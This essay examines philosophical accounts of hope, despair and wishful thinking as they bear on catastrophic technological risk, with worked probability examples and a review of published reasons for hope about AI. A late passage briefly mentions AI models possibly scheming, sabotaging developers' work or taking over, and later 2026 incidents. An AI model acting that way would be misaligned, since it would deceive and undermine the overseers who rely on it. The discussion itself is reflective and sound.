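# Hope in the face of catastrophic technological risk

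## What hope is, and how it differs from optimism and wishful thinking

A catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology causes harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of civilization or human extinction. The harm may come from deliberate use, as in a nuclear war, or from an accident, such as the escape of an engineered pathogen from a laboratory. It may also build up as a by-product of ordinary use, as climate change does when people burn coal for energy. Many people now count advanced artificial intelligence among these dangers. There are few past cases to use in estimating the odds of any of them, and the outcome depends in part on what people do.

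Anyone who takes catastrophic technological risk seriously has to decide what to hope for, and whether hoping will help or mislead. Philosophers have long disagreed about the value of hope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), Seneca advised his readers to avoid hope along with fear, Thomas Aquinas counted hope in God among the virtues, and Spinoza thought hope comes from a false belief, since in his view everything happens by necessity. The contemporary debate is narrower and is mostly about how to define hope and when it is rational.

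A person can hope for a particular outcome, or have a general openness towards the future with no outcome in view, which Andrew Chignell calls basal hope. His example of the first kind, in *The Focus Theory of Hope* (2022), is the hope that the Earth will not warm by more than two degrees. Arguments about catastrophe mostly concern this first kind, such as the hope that nobody launches the missiles or that the treaty holds.

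### The standard account

Most recent work starts from what philosophers call the standard account, in which hoping for an outcome is just desiring it and believing it possible. The idea goes back at least to Hobbes, and two papers from the 1960s gave it its modern form. R. S. Downie (1963) required that the hoper desire the outcome and that the outcome be physically possible, not just logically possible. It can be unlikely, but it cannot be certain. J. P. Day (1969) required only that the person wish for the outcome and give it some probability, however small.

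Hope includes a desire, unlike mere expectation, and a belief that the outcome is possible, unlike wishing. People can wish, but not hope, that they had been born to different parents or, as Chignell puts it, that the virus were made of ice cream. Downie's wording excludes hoping for miracles, but Chignell points out that many people do hope for them. The outcome doesn't have to be in the future. Luc Bovens, in *Hope* (2021), gives the case of someone who hopes that a fellow soldier, killed behind enemy lines, was not tortured first. Similarly, one can hope that last week's laboratory accident released nothing.

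Hope differs from optimism in that almost nobody in this literature sets a minimum probability for hope. Optimism is expecting the good outcome, which means assigning it a high probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests "more likely than not" as one place to draw the line. A pessimist expects the bad outcome but can still hope for the good one. Michael Milona and Katie Stockdale, in *Despair* (2025), mention a person who thinks poorly of her job prospects but still hopes they will improve. In ordinary English, too, someone can hope for an outcome without being hopeful that it will occur. Kwong, in *Despair and Hopelessness* (2023), argues from this that the word "hope" has two senses.

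### Two objections

Ariel Meirav's *The Nature of Hope* (2009) argues that hope must be more than a desire plus a belief in possibility, because two people can want the same thing equally and give it the same odds, yet only one of them hopes. One example, which Bovens brought into the philosophy of hope in 1999, comes from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. The prisoners Andy and Red want to escape equally badly, and both think escape is possible but very unlikely, yet Andy hopes and Red despairs. In another of Meirav's examples, quoted in Milona's *Finding Hope*, a man comes home delighted with a lottery ticket. His wife wants the money just as much and agrees that the chance is one in a hundred thousand, but she looks at him with amused indifference. Dentsoras (2026) makes the more general complaint that Day's and Downie's conditions are so loose that expectation, and in some cases even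 despair, can count as hope.

Other critics grant that a desire and a belief may be enough for a thin sort of hope, but object that they don't explain how hope sustains people. People sometimes work for years on a one-in-a-hundred chance and say that hope keeps them going. They had the desire all along, and believing that success is barely possible seems, if anything, like a reason to stop. Philip Pettit, Adrienne Martin and Cheshire Calhoun have each proposed a further element to explain this persistence. This objection is probably the more pressing of the two for catastrophic risk, since many people who work on these dangers think the odds are against them.

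### What might be missing

Bovens thinks that the missing element is mental imagery. On his view, to hope for something is to want it, to believe that it might or might not be so, and to spend some mental energy on what it would be like. A fan of the singer Lana Del Rey might love to see her live and know that she may well come to town, but hardly ever think about it. Bovens does not think that this fan is hoping for a concert. Huber, in *Imaginative Hope*, recalls an earlier example from Bovens in which a guest called Sophie arrives late at a party and asks the host whether he had hoped she would come. The host had believed that she might come, and she was welcome, but he had not hoped for it unless he had given the matter some thought. When people hope that something terrible will not happen, they imagine events unfolding without it.

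But Red can do all of this without hope. Milona and Stockdale, in their introductory essay *Hope*, report Martin's version of this objection, in which a prisoner with no hope of a pardon may still want one, believe it possible and fantasize about it. Critics have also argued that desire already involves mental imagery, in which case Bovens has added nothing. His examples do seem to show that hope requires some engagement of the mind, but they do not show what kind.

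On Chignell's theory, a person hopes for an outcome only if she takes it to be possible, desires it, and tends to focus on it as a possibility that nothing else "swamps". A consideration on the other side, such as the outcome's improbability, danger or wrongness, swamps the possibility when it tends to stand out more to her than the possibility does. Andy and Red agree on every fact, but Andy thinks the outcome is a one-in-a-million chance but *possible*, while Red thinks it is possible but a *one-in-a-million chance*.

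Because the focus is a tendency, it can lapse, as it does on Andy's bad days. Red may hope for a moment after talking to Andy and still not be a man who has hope. Chignell also describes a father who hopes that his children will live to eighty but seldom thinks about it except when something like climate change threatens their future, so when he does think about it, he nearly always has the danger in mind. Chignell says the father still has the hope as long as his underlying tendency is to see their reaching eighty as a live possibility.

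Milona and Stockdale object that despair is passive, in that nobody can simply decide to stop despairing. They describe a medical student at the top of the class, with supportive family and friends, who believes that despair about getting through is unwarranted but slips into it anyway. They find this hard to reconcile with Chignell's theory, presumably because people can often direct their attention, so if despair consisted of attention, it should be easier to stop than it is. The worry is fair, but Chignell can reply that people directly control only particular moments of attention. Their tendency to attend in a certain way changes slowly, if at all, through repeated effort, which fits the student's predicament fairly well.

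Meirav argues that hoping involves an attitude towards some external factor on which the outcome depends, such as other people, nature, fate or God. On this view, a person hopes if they see that factor as good and despairs if they don't. Two sailors may give themselves the same chance of surviving a voyage, but the one who believes the gods are on her side has hope, while the one who thinks the weather and the gods are indifferent has none. This view gets something right about catastrophic risk, where the outcome depends so much on what governments, companies and strangers do. But trust in an external factor seems neither necessary nor sufficient for hope. People hope to win lotteries without supposing that anything favours them, and in one of Milona's examples, a citizen can hope that a thoroughly corrupt political system will somehow produce a good result. Martin, meanwhile, describes a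 job-seeker who sees that her family and various social programmes are all supporting her but despairs anyway.

Milona would rather repair the standard account than add to it. He suggests that the belief in possibility has to act directly on the desire. Cynthia, in a restaurant, wants a slice of pie and assumes she will get one. When she is told that the kitchen often runs out, she starts looking for the waiter. Her desire now responds to the belief that pie is possible but not certain, and it has become a hope. In despair, the belief does not act on the desire, which remains a wish. Chignell is not persuaded. Suppose Red wants to get out, and so watches Andy dig behind the toilet month after month. Red's desire is responding to the possibility of escape, but he may still despair of escaping.

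None of these proposals has won general acceptance, but they agree that Andy's extra ingredient is not a higher credence. Hope adds something to wanting an outcome and thinking it possible. Whether that is attention, trust or a readiness to act, a person can have it without thinking the outcome more likely.

### Despair, fatalism and wishful thinking

Milona and Stockdale think it too strong to define despair, as some philosophers have, as the belief that the good outcome is no longer possible. A cat owner can despair of her cat living to twenty while believing that it might. On their own theory, despair is a form of sadness in which a person feels that she has lost her reasons to take seriously what she wants. Leonhard Menges and Hannah Altehenger, in *The Value of Climate Despair* (2025), describe a woman from Kiritimati, a Pacific atoll, to whom it seems more and more likely that rising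 seas will make her home unbearable. She thinks a great loss very likely, suffers severely, and withdraws. They defend her despair as an apt way of grasping how bad the situation is. Both accounts connect despair with a loss of motivation, which is what matters for dangers that people can still reduce. To despair of an outcome, then, is to want it and think it possible but no longer orient oneself towards it.

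Philosophers have not settled whether people can hope for something and despair of it at the same time. Milona assumed in *Finding Hope* that they cannot, but he and Stockdale now argue that they can.

Fatalism is the belief that nothing one does affects the outcome. It often accompanies despair, but people can easily have one without the other. A fatalist may be cheerful if he thinks the disaster was never going to happen. A person in despair may know that her work would improve the odds a little and still be unable to care.

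Wishful thinking is believing something, or believing it more strongly, because one wants it to be true. Bovens describes it as thinking the chances are higher than the evidence dictates. He thinks hope makes it harder to stick to the evidence, as having peanuts within reach makes self-control harder, but that hope does not have to lead to wishful thinking. He offers two explanations for the difficulty. One is that vivid imagery may blur the line between what we have pictured and what is real, as it does with supposed memories of early childhood. The other is that people generalize wrongly from cases where hope helps. Hoping to jump across a creek improves the chance of clearing it, and people carry the lesson over to things hope cannot affect, such as the weather at next Sunday's picnic. This second mistake is easy to make about a technological danger, because the outcome depends partly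 on effort, but much of it does not depend on any one person's effort. Both explanations are conjectures, although psychologists have tested how strongly desire affects belief.

### Three people and a 10% chance

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of avoiding some disaster, and three colleagues have read it. Ana and Ben both believe the chance is 10%, but Ana keeps working on safeguards while Ben gives up. Clara wants safety so much that she believes the chance is 60%.

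Ana hopes and Ben despairs, but they already agree about the evidence, so arguing about it further would not resolve their difference. Ana's mind keeps returning to the one chance in ten, and she acts on it, while Ben's returns to the other nine. Their conduct alone would not prove this. Ana might be working without hope, to keep a promise or earn a salary. Ben might have stopped for a good reason, such as that his particular project could not change the odds and another job would do more good. The example assumes that neither is the case. Ben wants the disaster averted as much as Ana does and knows that his work would help a little, but he can no longer see the point.

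Clara is a wishful thinker. The evidence supports odds of 1 to 9 in favour of safety, but she has moved to 3 to 2, a shift by a factor of 13.5, without learning anything new. Hope and wishful thinking can occur together, and Clara may well have both, since she wants a safe outcome, thinks it possible and dwells on it.

Ana and Clara both want safety and are working hard for it, but Clara's mistake matters once they have to make a decision. Suppose a shelter costs $5 million and would prevent $10 million of losses if the disaster comes. Ana gives the disaster a 90% chance, so she expects the shelter to prevent $9 million of losses and builds it. Clara gives the disaster a 40% chance, so she expects the shelter to prevent $4 million of losses and does not build it.

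Clara is also an optimist, since she expects things to go well, but optimism is not her error. Optimism depends on how high a person's credence is, while wishful thinking depends on how the person came to have it. A fourth colleague, Dev, studies a different danger, where the evidence supports a 95% chance of safety, and he believes 95%. He is more optimistic than Clara and has made no mistake. He may not even be hoping, if he takes safety for granted and never thinks about it. If Clara's wishes had raised her credence only from 10% to 30%, she would still be a wishful thinker, but she would be a pessimist.

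### Two standards for judging hope

Philosophers judge hope by an epistemic standard and a practical one. To meet the epistemic standard, the outcome must in fact be possible and the hoper's credence must be justified. Andy Mueller's minimum requirement is that a person cannot rationally hope for something she knows will not happen. An islander who knows that the sea will take her house cannot rationally hope that it will be spared. This test is very permissive for hopes about the future. Ana passes because she gives safety a 10% chance, and so does not know that the disaster will come. A person whose evidence gave her one chance in a million would also pass, as long as she still did not know that the disaster would come. Darrel Moellendorf and Stockdale have argued for a stricter rule, on which hope is rational only if the outcome also reaches some degree of probability.

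Clara's case shows why the epistemic standard needs both its questions. She is right that safety is possible, but her figure of 60% fails the standard.

Hope meets the practical standard when it serves the person's ends. Chignell gives two cases where it does not. Someone with an all-consuming hope of winning the lottery is liable to end up poor, and a beginner who fervently hopes to make it down an expert ski slope is liable to end up paralysed. The low odds are only part of the problem, because a person who fixes on one very unlikely outcome also tends to overlook likelier ones, run unreasonable risks and skip precautions. But Chignell adds that a very ill patient may gain a great deal from fervently hoping to survive at equally long odds. Hope can also do harm when the odds are not long. In Bovens's example, hoping that a mark on the skin is harmless can keep a person from having a doctor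 look at it. Ana's hope serves her ends if it keeps her working on the safeguards, but works against them if she becomes so attached to one of them that she forgets about the shelter.

Hope can have value even when it doesn't affect the outcome. Bovens has argued that hoping can be worthwhile when we can do nothing to bring about what we hope for, because imagining it is pleasant, because hoping teaches us what we care about, and because dwelling on another person's good is part of loving them. Claudia Blöser and Titus Stahl hold that some hopes are rational because they help to make people who they are. Someone who has spent her career trying to prevent nuclear war might defend her hope as part of who she is, without claiming that it makes war less likely.

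Philosophers disagree about how the standards combine. Martin gives priority to the practical one, while Miriam Schleiffer McCormick holds that both contribute equally and are intertwined. Clara's case complicates the question. Perhaps she would have gone home with Ben if she had believed the chance was 10%, and only her belief that it is 60% keeps her at her desk. In that case, her belief serves an end she has good reason to pursue, even though the evidence does not support it and the shelter remains unbuilt.

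## Hope that rests on plans and work

In the example of Ana and Clara, the evidence fixed the odds before anyone got to work. With real dangers, people know the odds only roughly, and their work helps determine them. One long-standing view of hope starts from this fact and holds that people facing a catastrophe have grounds for hope when they are carrying out a plan to avert it.

### Working hope

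In *Hope in the Age of AI*, the law professor Margaret Hu defends a recent version of the view. She was responding to a May 2023 statement in which dozens of AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She asks how people can keep hoping after such a warning, and argues that they must first face the threat honestly, without despairing. Only then can they picture a different future, which they must pursue through "technical, legal, institutional, and administrative mitigation". Hu sees pursuing this mitigation as the way people hope, rather than as something they do once they have hope.

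Hu describes a "working hope" in which professionals combine their expertise with a sense of moral responsibility and do their jobs in a way that serves society today and prepares it for the dangers ahead. She wants engineers to talk to lawmakers, regulators and civil society groups, and lawyers to talk to engineers, security researchers and the military. Most of her examples are legal or institutional. She praises the European Union for its data protection law and its AI Act, which was still a proposal when she wrote, and she is encouraged by a network of more than fifty universities that studies how technology can serve the public.

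Hu's main example is the founding of the United States. She describes the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution as radical legal inventions, and James Madison as a researcher who drew on history, philosophy, science and commerce to design a government. The founders could realize their vision only through this legal work, so Hu sees the work itself as an expression of their hope. The example shows that people can invent new institutions, which matters for a danger that no existing institution can handle. But Hu has picked an invention that lasted. The founders' first attempt, the Articles of Confederation, failed within a decade, and the Constitution left slavery in place, over which the country later fought a civil war. Legal invention can do much to fulfill a hope, but we can learn little from one success about how often it does so.

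Hu concedes that pinning humanity's future on interdisciplinary research and better university leadership "may sound insufficient" beside a warning of extinction. She replies that true hope is a choice to work together, and to work well, for the common good. She never claims that people will avoid the harm, and a bad outcome would not refute her view, since people can make that choice and still fail. Montana's TikTok ban, which she mentions as a legal innovation that critics called unenforceable, never took effect because a federal judge blocked it.

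This protection has a drawback, though. If hope is simply a choice to work together, then a colleague who works on safeguards only to keep a promise has hope too, and we saw that she may not have any. Hu's view is stronger as a claim about what hope should rest on than as a definition of hope.

### Meliorism and militant optimism

Philosophers argued for this kind of hope long before people worried about AI. In his 1907 lectures *Pragmatism*, William James called his position meliorism. He described optimists as thinking the world's salvation is inevitable, and pessimists as thinking it impossible. A meliorist thinks it is possible, and that it becomes more likely as people bring about more of the conditions it depends on.

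James used the example of a chicken to explain what he meant by "possible". Calling a chicken possible may mean only that the idea contains no contradiction. It means much more if there is an actual egg, a hen to sit on it, and no skunk or small boy nearby to interfere. The possibility becomes better grounded as more of these conditions are met. For a treaty against engineered pathogens, the conditions might include a draft text, a few governments willing to sign, and laboratories that would let inspectors in. Someone who hopes for the treaty and helps to draft it therefore gives herself better grounds for hope.

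James gives the best argument for tying hope to work. On the standard account, any possibility is enough for hope. James adds that a possibility can be well or badly grounded, and that people can improve its grounds. A forecaster who left out what people will do about a danger would get the odds wrong.

But James was thinking of everyone's combined effort. He imagined a creator offering people a place in a world that is not certain to be saved, and whose safety depends on each of them doing their best. A single worker cannot count on everyone else to do their best. Her draft treaty may improve the odds very little if no government wants to sign it, and she would be wrong to think the odds are better just because she has been working hard.

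John Dewey gave a more practical account of meliorism in *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920). He defined it as the belief that people can improve present conditions, however good or bad, and thought it encouraged them to study both the means of improvement and the obstacles. He complained that wholesale optimism has much the same effect as pessimism, because people who believe all is well have no reason to look for remedies.

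Ernst Bloch, a German Marxist who wrote most of *The Principle of Hope* in exile in the United States between 1938 and 1947, called his version of hope "militant optimism". He meant an attitude towards a future that is still undecided but that people can decide through work. He despised the belief that progress comes by itself and thought some pessimism was healthier, so a militant optimist need not be an optimist in the sense used in this report. Bloch also separated abstract utopias, which are only wishes, from concrete ones, which build on tendencies already present in society. The distinction is useful, but people have to identify the tendencies correctly, and Bloch was confident that they pointed towards socialism. Hans Jonas later answered him by making a case for fear.

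### Agency and pathways

The American psychologist C. R. Snyder made a similar idea measurable. In *The Will and the Ways* (1991), he and his colleagues defined hope as a state with two parts: agency, a person's sense that she has the determination to pursue her goals, and pathways, her sense that she can find routes to them. A person with only one of these either is eager but stuck or knows what to do but cannot get started. Snyder's questionnaire for adults has four statements about each part and four that are not scored, and people rate how well each statement fits them. A typical pathways statement is about being able to think of many ways out of a jam.

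Snyder's definition of hope is narrower than most philosophers would accept, because it requires a route to the hoped-for outcome. Someone can hope that a leaked pathogen will turn out to be harmless without having any way to make it so. For hopes that depend on effort, however, Snyder describes fairly well what Hu wants people to have. He also suggests that a person can keep going at long odds because she can see what to do next.

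The questionnaire measures *perceived* routes, which may not work. Clara, the wishful thinker, could list five ways to avert the disaster, feel sure she could pursue them all, and score high even if none would work. Ana might have checked the same five routes, crossed off three, and scored lower as a result. That is fine if the questionnaire is meant to measure a state of mind, but a high score cannot show that a hope rests on a workable plan. Hu's first step, the honest look, therefore has to be taken separately.

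### Whether a plan needs a picture of a good future

Hu also asks for "a courageous alternative vision of the future", so for her a list of safeguards is not enough. Many people who want such a vision now use the term "existential hope", although it began as a more technical term. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They called the reverse, an event after which there is much more expected value than before, an existential eucatastrophe. They took the word from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

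Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 and any other future is worth nothing. A world with a 60% chance of flourishing then has an expected value of 60. If a totalitarian regime takes over and cuts the chance to 5%, the expected value falls to 5. Under these definitions, that is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. If people later overthrow the regime and the chance returns to 60%, the gain of 55 is an existential eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life was probably another eucatastrophe.

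"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" defines an existential hope as the chance of a eucatastrophe, an event that makes the expected value of the future much higher. This chance is the counterpart of an existential risk, and it could exist even if nobody hoped for anything. The paper concludes that people should seek eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes, but it does not say that they need to picture a good future to do so. Even a mundane safeguard could count as a eucatastrophe if it raised the odds of survival enough.

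The term has since come to cover the attitude as well. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, runs a project called Existential Hope, whose newsletter, *Existential Hope* (2026), has carried pieces on imagination as a missing skill and on the best futures AI could bring. SJ Beard, a philosopher who spent a decade at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, uses the term differently in the book *Existential Hope* (2025). Beard argues that people need to overcome a sense of individual powerlessness, find shared hopes, and use them to tackle the dangers. According to Stephen Cherry's review of the book (2025), Beard is critical of striving for utopia and thinks hope grows out of courage, curiosity and compassion.

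The demand for a picture of a good future has some merit. Someone who only wants to avoid a nuclear war has no reason to prefer a free world to a tyranny that also avoids one, and a plan that aims only at survival might lead to either. Bovens would add that imagining the good outcome is part of hoping for it. But people who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that they don't want a pandemic, and a plan that required them to settle their disagreement first might never get to preventing one. In a 1955 essay quoted in Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the mathematician John von Neumann thought it unreasonable to ask in advance for a complete recipe for surviving technology, and saw no safeguard except "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". If he was right, a fairly rough picture is enough, and people should expect to revise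 it.

### Plans and reasons for hope about AI

Several people who take the danger from AI seriously have published their reasons for hope. An early example is *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* (2023) by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at the AI company Anthropic and wrote for colleagues who had grown more pessimistic. Attempts to train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless were going better than he had expected, and so was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He thought developers could test a model repeatedly during training and stop unless they had a positive case that it was safe. He also thought that if one major company saw something really frightening, the others would agree to pause.

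A reader asked Hatfield-Dodds for a second list, of the truths he had left out because they did not support hope. He answered that hope is an attitude to the facts, not a claim about them. He then said that he found a 95% chance of human extinction in his lifetime credible, and that a 90% chance of AI disempowering everyone this century seemed more credible to him than a 10% chance. So his hope was compatible with very bad odds. But his answer only partly fits his own essay, which also bases hope on factual claims. One is that other companies would join a pause, and if that is false, he has one less reason for hope.

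In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), Holden Karnofsky proposed a set of measures that would each help a little if partly successful and a lot if fully successful. He called it a "playbook" rather than a "plan" because he thought people need a plan when they will almost certainly fail by default and must achieve several difficult things to succeed. He thought there was a fair chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without much more effort. His four measures were research on making AI systems do what people intend, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and better security against theft. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic, an AI company, which is relevant to the third measure.

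Hope that rests on a plan can be much more fragile than hope that rests on a playbook, a set of measures that can each help even if others fail. If a plan needs four independent steps to succeed, and each has a 50% chance, the plan works about 6% of the time. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 50%, and that each of four measures, if it works, removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The risk falls to about 20% if all four work, and to 32% if only two do.

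But she can justify the second calculation only if the starting odds are decent and the measures do not undermine one another. Karnofsky acknowledged that many people thought the odds were not decent and that the situation called for a plan. On the second condition, he called helping an AI company the trickiest item on his list, because a company that sets out to be careful can still do enormous harm.

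Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, think disaster is the default outcome. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, for instance by tracking the specialized chips that developers need. Governments would not have to use it at once, but Barnett and Scher want them to use it eventually, for a halt that might last decades. They accept that the political will is lacking and for now ask only that humanity keep the option open.

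Barnett and Scher are not writing about hope, but their proposal includes three of Hu's four kinds of mitigation almost word for word. They also show how little optimism such a plan requires. They expect catastrophe on the present course, describe their favoured option as difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy", and admit that an authoritarian government might abuse it. They have described the outcome they want but are still looking for some of the means to reach it. Much of their report consists of research questions, about 400 in all, including how to design the Off Switch in detail.

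A more recent list, *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), still answered no, though its author had grown more pessimistic since 2024. The older reasons were that most people in the industry do not want to die, the American public distrusts AI, and most of the government institutes and company teams that work on safety had survived. The new reasons were that Anthropic, which the author considered more safety-minded than its rivals, had caught up with them, and that improvised safety methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. The author had seen no models pursuing coherent goals of their own and no deliberate sabotage of the companies' work. That judgement was based on the record up to April, and incidents later in 2026 have made it harder to rely on.

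Several readers questioned whether the reasons pointed towards hope. The public dislikes AI mainly because of jobs and electricity, as the author granted, and one reader worried that policies to satisfy those complaints would do nothing to prevent extinction, or would even hinder efforts to prevent it. Another thought that the good behaviour of current models might be a missed opportunity, since catching a model scheming while it was still weak would give people a powerful argument for slowing down. The same fact can support one route to safety and weaken another, so a list of encouraging facts is hard to weigh without knowing which plan each fact is supposed to help.

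### Working as if on a tightrope

Someone who doubts that any of these plans will succeed may still wonder how to choose between them. One popular piece of advice comes from a talk that Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave in London in May 2023. In his slides, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Garfinkel describes three scenarios. In the first, we are a bowling ball in a lane with bumpers, and will be safe whatever we do. In the second, we are drifting towards a waterfall, and nothing can save us. In the third, we are on a tightrope, and careful action decides whether we get across. He advises people who work on these risks to assume, for the most part, that they are on the tightrope. Alexander Saeri's 2023 write-up of the talk, which has the same title and is based on a recording, has a shipwreck in place of the waterfall.

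This is good advice for choosing between projects. Suppose a researcher gives the tightrope scenario a 20% chance. One job would raise the chance of getting across by 4 percentage points and another by 2, and neither would make any difference in the bumpers or waterfall scenarios. Multiplied by 20%, the first job adds 0.8 points to the overall chance of safety and the second adds 0.4. If she gave the tightrope only a 2% chance, the gains would be 0.08 and 0.04. The first job adds twice as much either way, so she can compare the two without knowing how likely the tightrope is.

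The advice to assume a tightrope is bad for estimating the odds. The researcher's overall chance of safety is the 10% from the bumpers plus half of the 20% from the tightrope, or 20%. If she comes to believe her working assumption, she will put it at 50%, though she has learned nothing that supports the change. This is much the same mistake as Clara's, except that the researcher has been misled by a habit of work rather than a wish. The habit could also make her too gloomy. If the bumpers had a 70% chance and the waterfall 10%, her overall chance of safety would be 80%, but she would still put it at 50%.

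The wrong estimate can then lead to wrong decisions, as it did when Clara turned down the shelter. If the disaster would leave survivors, a shelter matters most in the scenario where nobody can prevent the disaster. Saeri's advice to act as if on the tightrope "regardless of its probability" doesn't account for this, because it rests on the claim that people's actions matter in no other scenario.

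The probability also matters when a person is deciding whether to do this work. If the researcher could treat malaria patients instead, that work would do the same good whatever happened with AI, but her safety work would be worth a tenth as much if the tightrope's probability were 2% rather than 20%. Probability matters too for measures that have drawbacks in every scenario. A long halt to AI development, for example, would delay medical and economic benefits even if the technology was safe all along. Garfinkel is more careful than Saeri on this point. He recommends "special attention" to the tightrope even if its probability "is not very high", but only "all else equal", and these cases don't meet that condition.

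People can also make one convenient assumption after another. A researcher might assume that she is on the tightrope, then that governments will cooperate, then that her favourite technique will work. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, she is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%, and she may be neglecting work that would help in the other 99.2%. Jeffrey Ladish gave similar advice in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, but warned readers not to rely entirely on one unlikely scheme. In card games such as Magic, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and a good player chooses moves that would work if one of them turned up. Ladish suggested that his readers might have to spend most of their time looking for outs.

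One reader objected in a comment on Ladish's post that a player who thinks she is losing may have misread the game. If her position is better than she believes, a desperate move will do worse than ordinary good play. The reader concluded that people should not play to their outs until they are extremely sure they know all of them. That standard is too strict when the danger may arrive before anyone can meet it. But the researcher still needs an honest estimate of the odds, even while she works as if on the tightrope, because without one she cannot tell whether her position is desperate enough to justify a gamble.

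## Hope when success is unlikely

An honest estimate of the odds of success may be very low. *Hope, Pessimism, and the Shape of a Just Climate Future* (Lenzi 2023) cites a survey in which 82% of authors from the UN's climate panel expected to see catastrophic climate change in their lifetimes. The standard account of hope still allows people to hope when the odds are this low. But philosophers disagree about how people can act on a small chance without fooling themselves, and about whether a chance can be so small that people should stop hoping.

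### When a small improvement is worth a great effort

In an invented example, a disaster threatens an island of one million people and will kill either everyone or no one. The chance of survival is 5%, and 200 engineers could raise it to 6% by working for ten years. That extra percentage point would save 10,000 lives in expectation for 2,000 years of work in total, an average of five lives per year of work. The engineers can see that this is far more than most people achieve in a year while believing that the island will probably be lost. A rise from 50% to 51% would save the same number of lives on average.

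The calculation depends on the engineers being right that their work raises the chance of success by one percentage point. If it raises the chance by only a hundredth of a point, each year of work saves a twentieth of a life. An engineer can be honest about how bad the odds are and still deceive herself about how much she improves them.

Even if she has the figures right, she will probably fail. They imply a 94% chance that everyone dies even if she works on the problem for ten years, and in most of the cases where people survive, they would have survived without her work. She can accept this and agree that the work is worth doing, but still find it hard to motivate herself. Pettit, Martin and Calhoun each have an account of how hope could help her.

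### Acting as if the prospect were good

Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, starts from the advice that people who agree to pay a builder $100,000 should make all their other decisions, such as which furniture to buy, as if the work will cost $110,000. They don't have to believe that the price will rise, but they set their belief about it aside when they make those decisions. This protects them against an overrun and keeps them from rethinking the budget every time the price of some material changes.

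Pettit thinks hope works in the same way, except that it protects people from losing heart. A person who hopes in his "substantial" sense wants an outcome, knows it is uncertain, and acts as if it will happen or has a good chance of happening. She keeps acting this way even as her credence rises and falls. Pettit calls this "cognitive resolve" and compares it to having a plan. A plan saves people from reconsidering whenever their desires change, and hope does the same when their beliefs change.

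Pettit defends this as rational because people, unlike Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, cannot adjust calmly to every fact. Someone who learns that her venture has a 10% chance may become too discouraged to try properly, which lowers the chance below 10%. If hope gets her to try, she can "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". Pettit also doesn't think she is deceiving herself, since she can say openly what she is doing. She knows her hope is fragile, so she may ask a friend not to go through the statistics with her, but she can still be under no illusion about the odds.

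Pettit thinks that groups need this kind of hope too. Each member wants some assurance that the others will do their share, and the evidence seldom provides it, so they all agree to act as if everyone will. On his account, groups often break up when their members stop acting this way and go back to their private doubts. That could easily happen to people working against nuclear war or climate change, which nobody can prevent alone.

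### Taking the odds as they are

Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually see themselves as acting as if the odds were better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks hopeful people take the odds as they are and consider them good enough to try. Her main example, described in Stonestreet's review of *How We Hope*, is of two patients with advanced cancer, Alan and Bess, who have run out of standard treatments. Both badly want a cure, and both have joined an early trial of a drug that they know has a 1% chance of helping them. Alan says he joined mainly to help future patients, but Bess says she joined for the 1% chance.

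On Martin's account, Bess treats the 1% chance as licensing her to count her desire for a cure as a reason to plan, daydream and feel optimistic. Whether a small chance licenses this depends on what else a person needs to do. Bess may need the hope to hold herself together. As Catherine Rioux's survey *Hope* (2021) explains, Alan may need his energy to prepare for death, in which case the same 1% chance does not license it for him. Neither patient has to misjudge the odds or pretend they are different.

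This suits the engineers better than Pettit's account does. One percentage point is good enough, and they don't need to act as if the island will probably survive. But Pettit was worried about people who lose heart even though they already know their work is worthwhile, and telling them again that the odds are good enough may not help.

Calhoun has more to offer people who think success is unlikely. She distinguishes the idea of the future that people use in planning from their felt sense of what will happen. A person who despairs feels that she will fail, so her efforts seem wasted even as she makes them. A hopeful person feels that she will succeed, which makes it easier for her to do what she already thinks she should. Calhoun thinks her estimate of the odds should still follow the evidence. An engineer trying to save an island could report a 6% chance of success and still go to work feeling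 that the island will be full of people in twenty years.

Rioux wonders, as critics of Bovens did, whether this adds anything to strong desire. That is a problem for Calhoun's definition of hope, but it matters less to the engineer. She has more reason to worry about Bovens's warning, since a vivid sense of success could distort her estimates.

### A bold plan and a fallback

Following Pettit's rule can lead people to choose the worse of two plans. In a second invented example, a planner has money for only one plan. The bold plan would save 100 units of whatever is at stake if it worked and nothing if it failed, while the fallback would save 20 units for certain. The evidence supports her 10% credence that the bold plan will work, so that plan would save 10 units on average and the fallback is better. But if she hopes for the bold plan in Pettit's sense and acts as if it had a 50% chance,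 she will value it at 50 units and choose it. She then gives up 10 units on average and has a 90% chance of saving nothing.

Unlike Clara, who turned down the shelter because her credence was wrong, the planner makes this mistake without any false beliefs. She has the right credence but has stopped using it.

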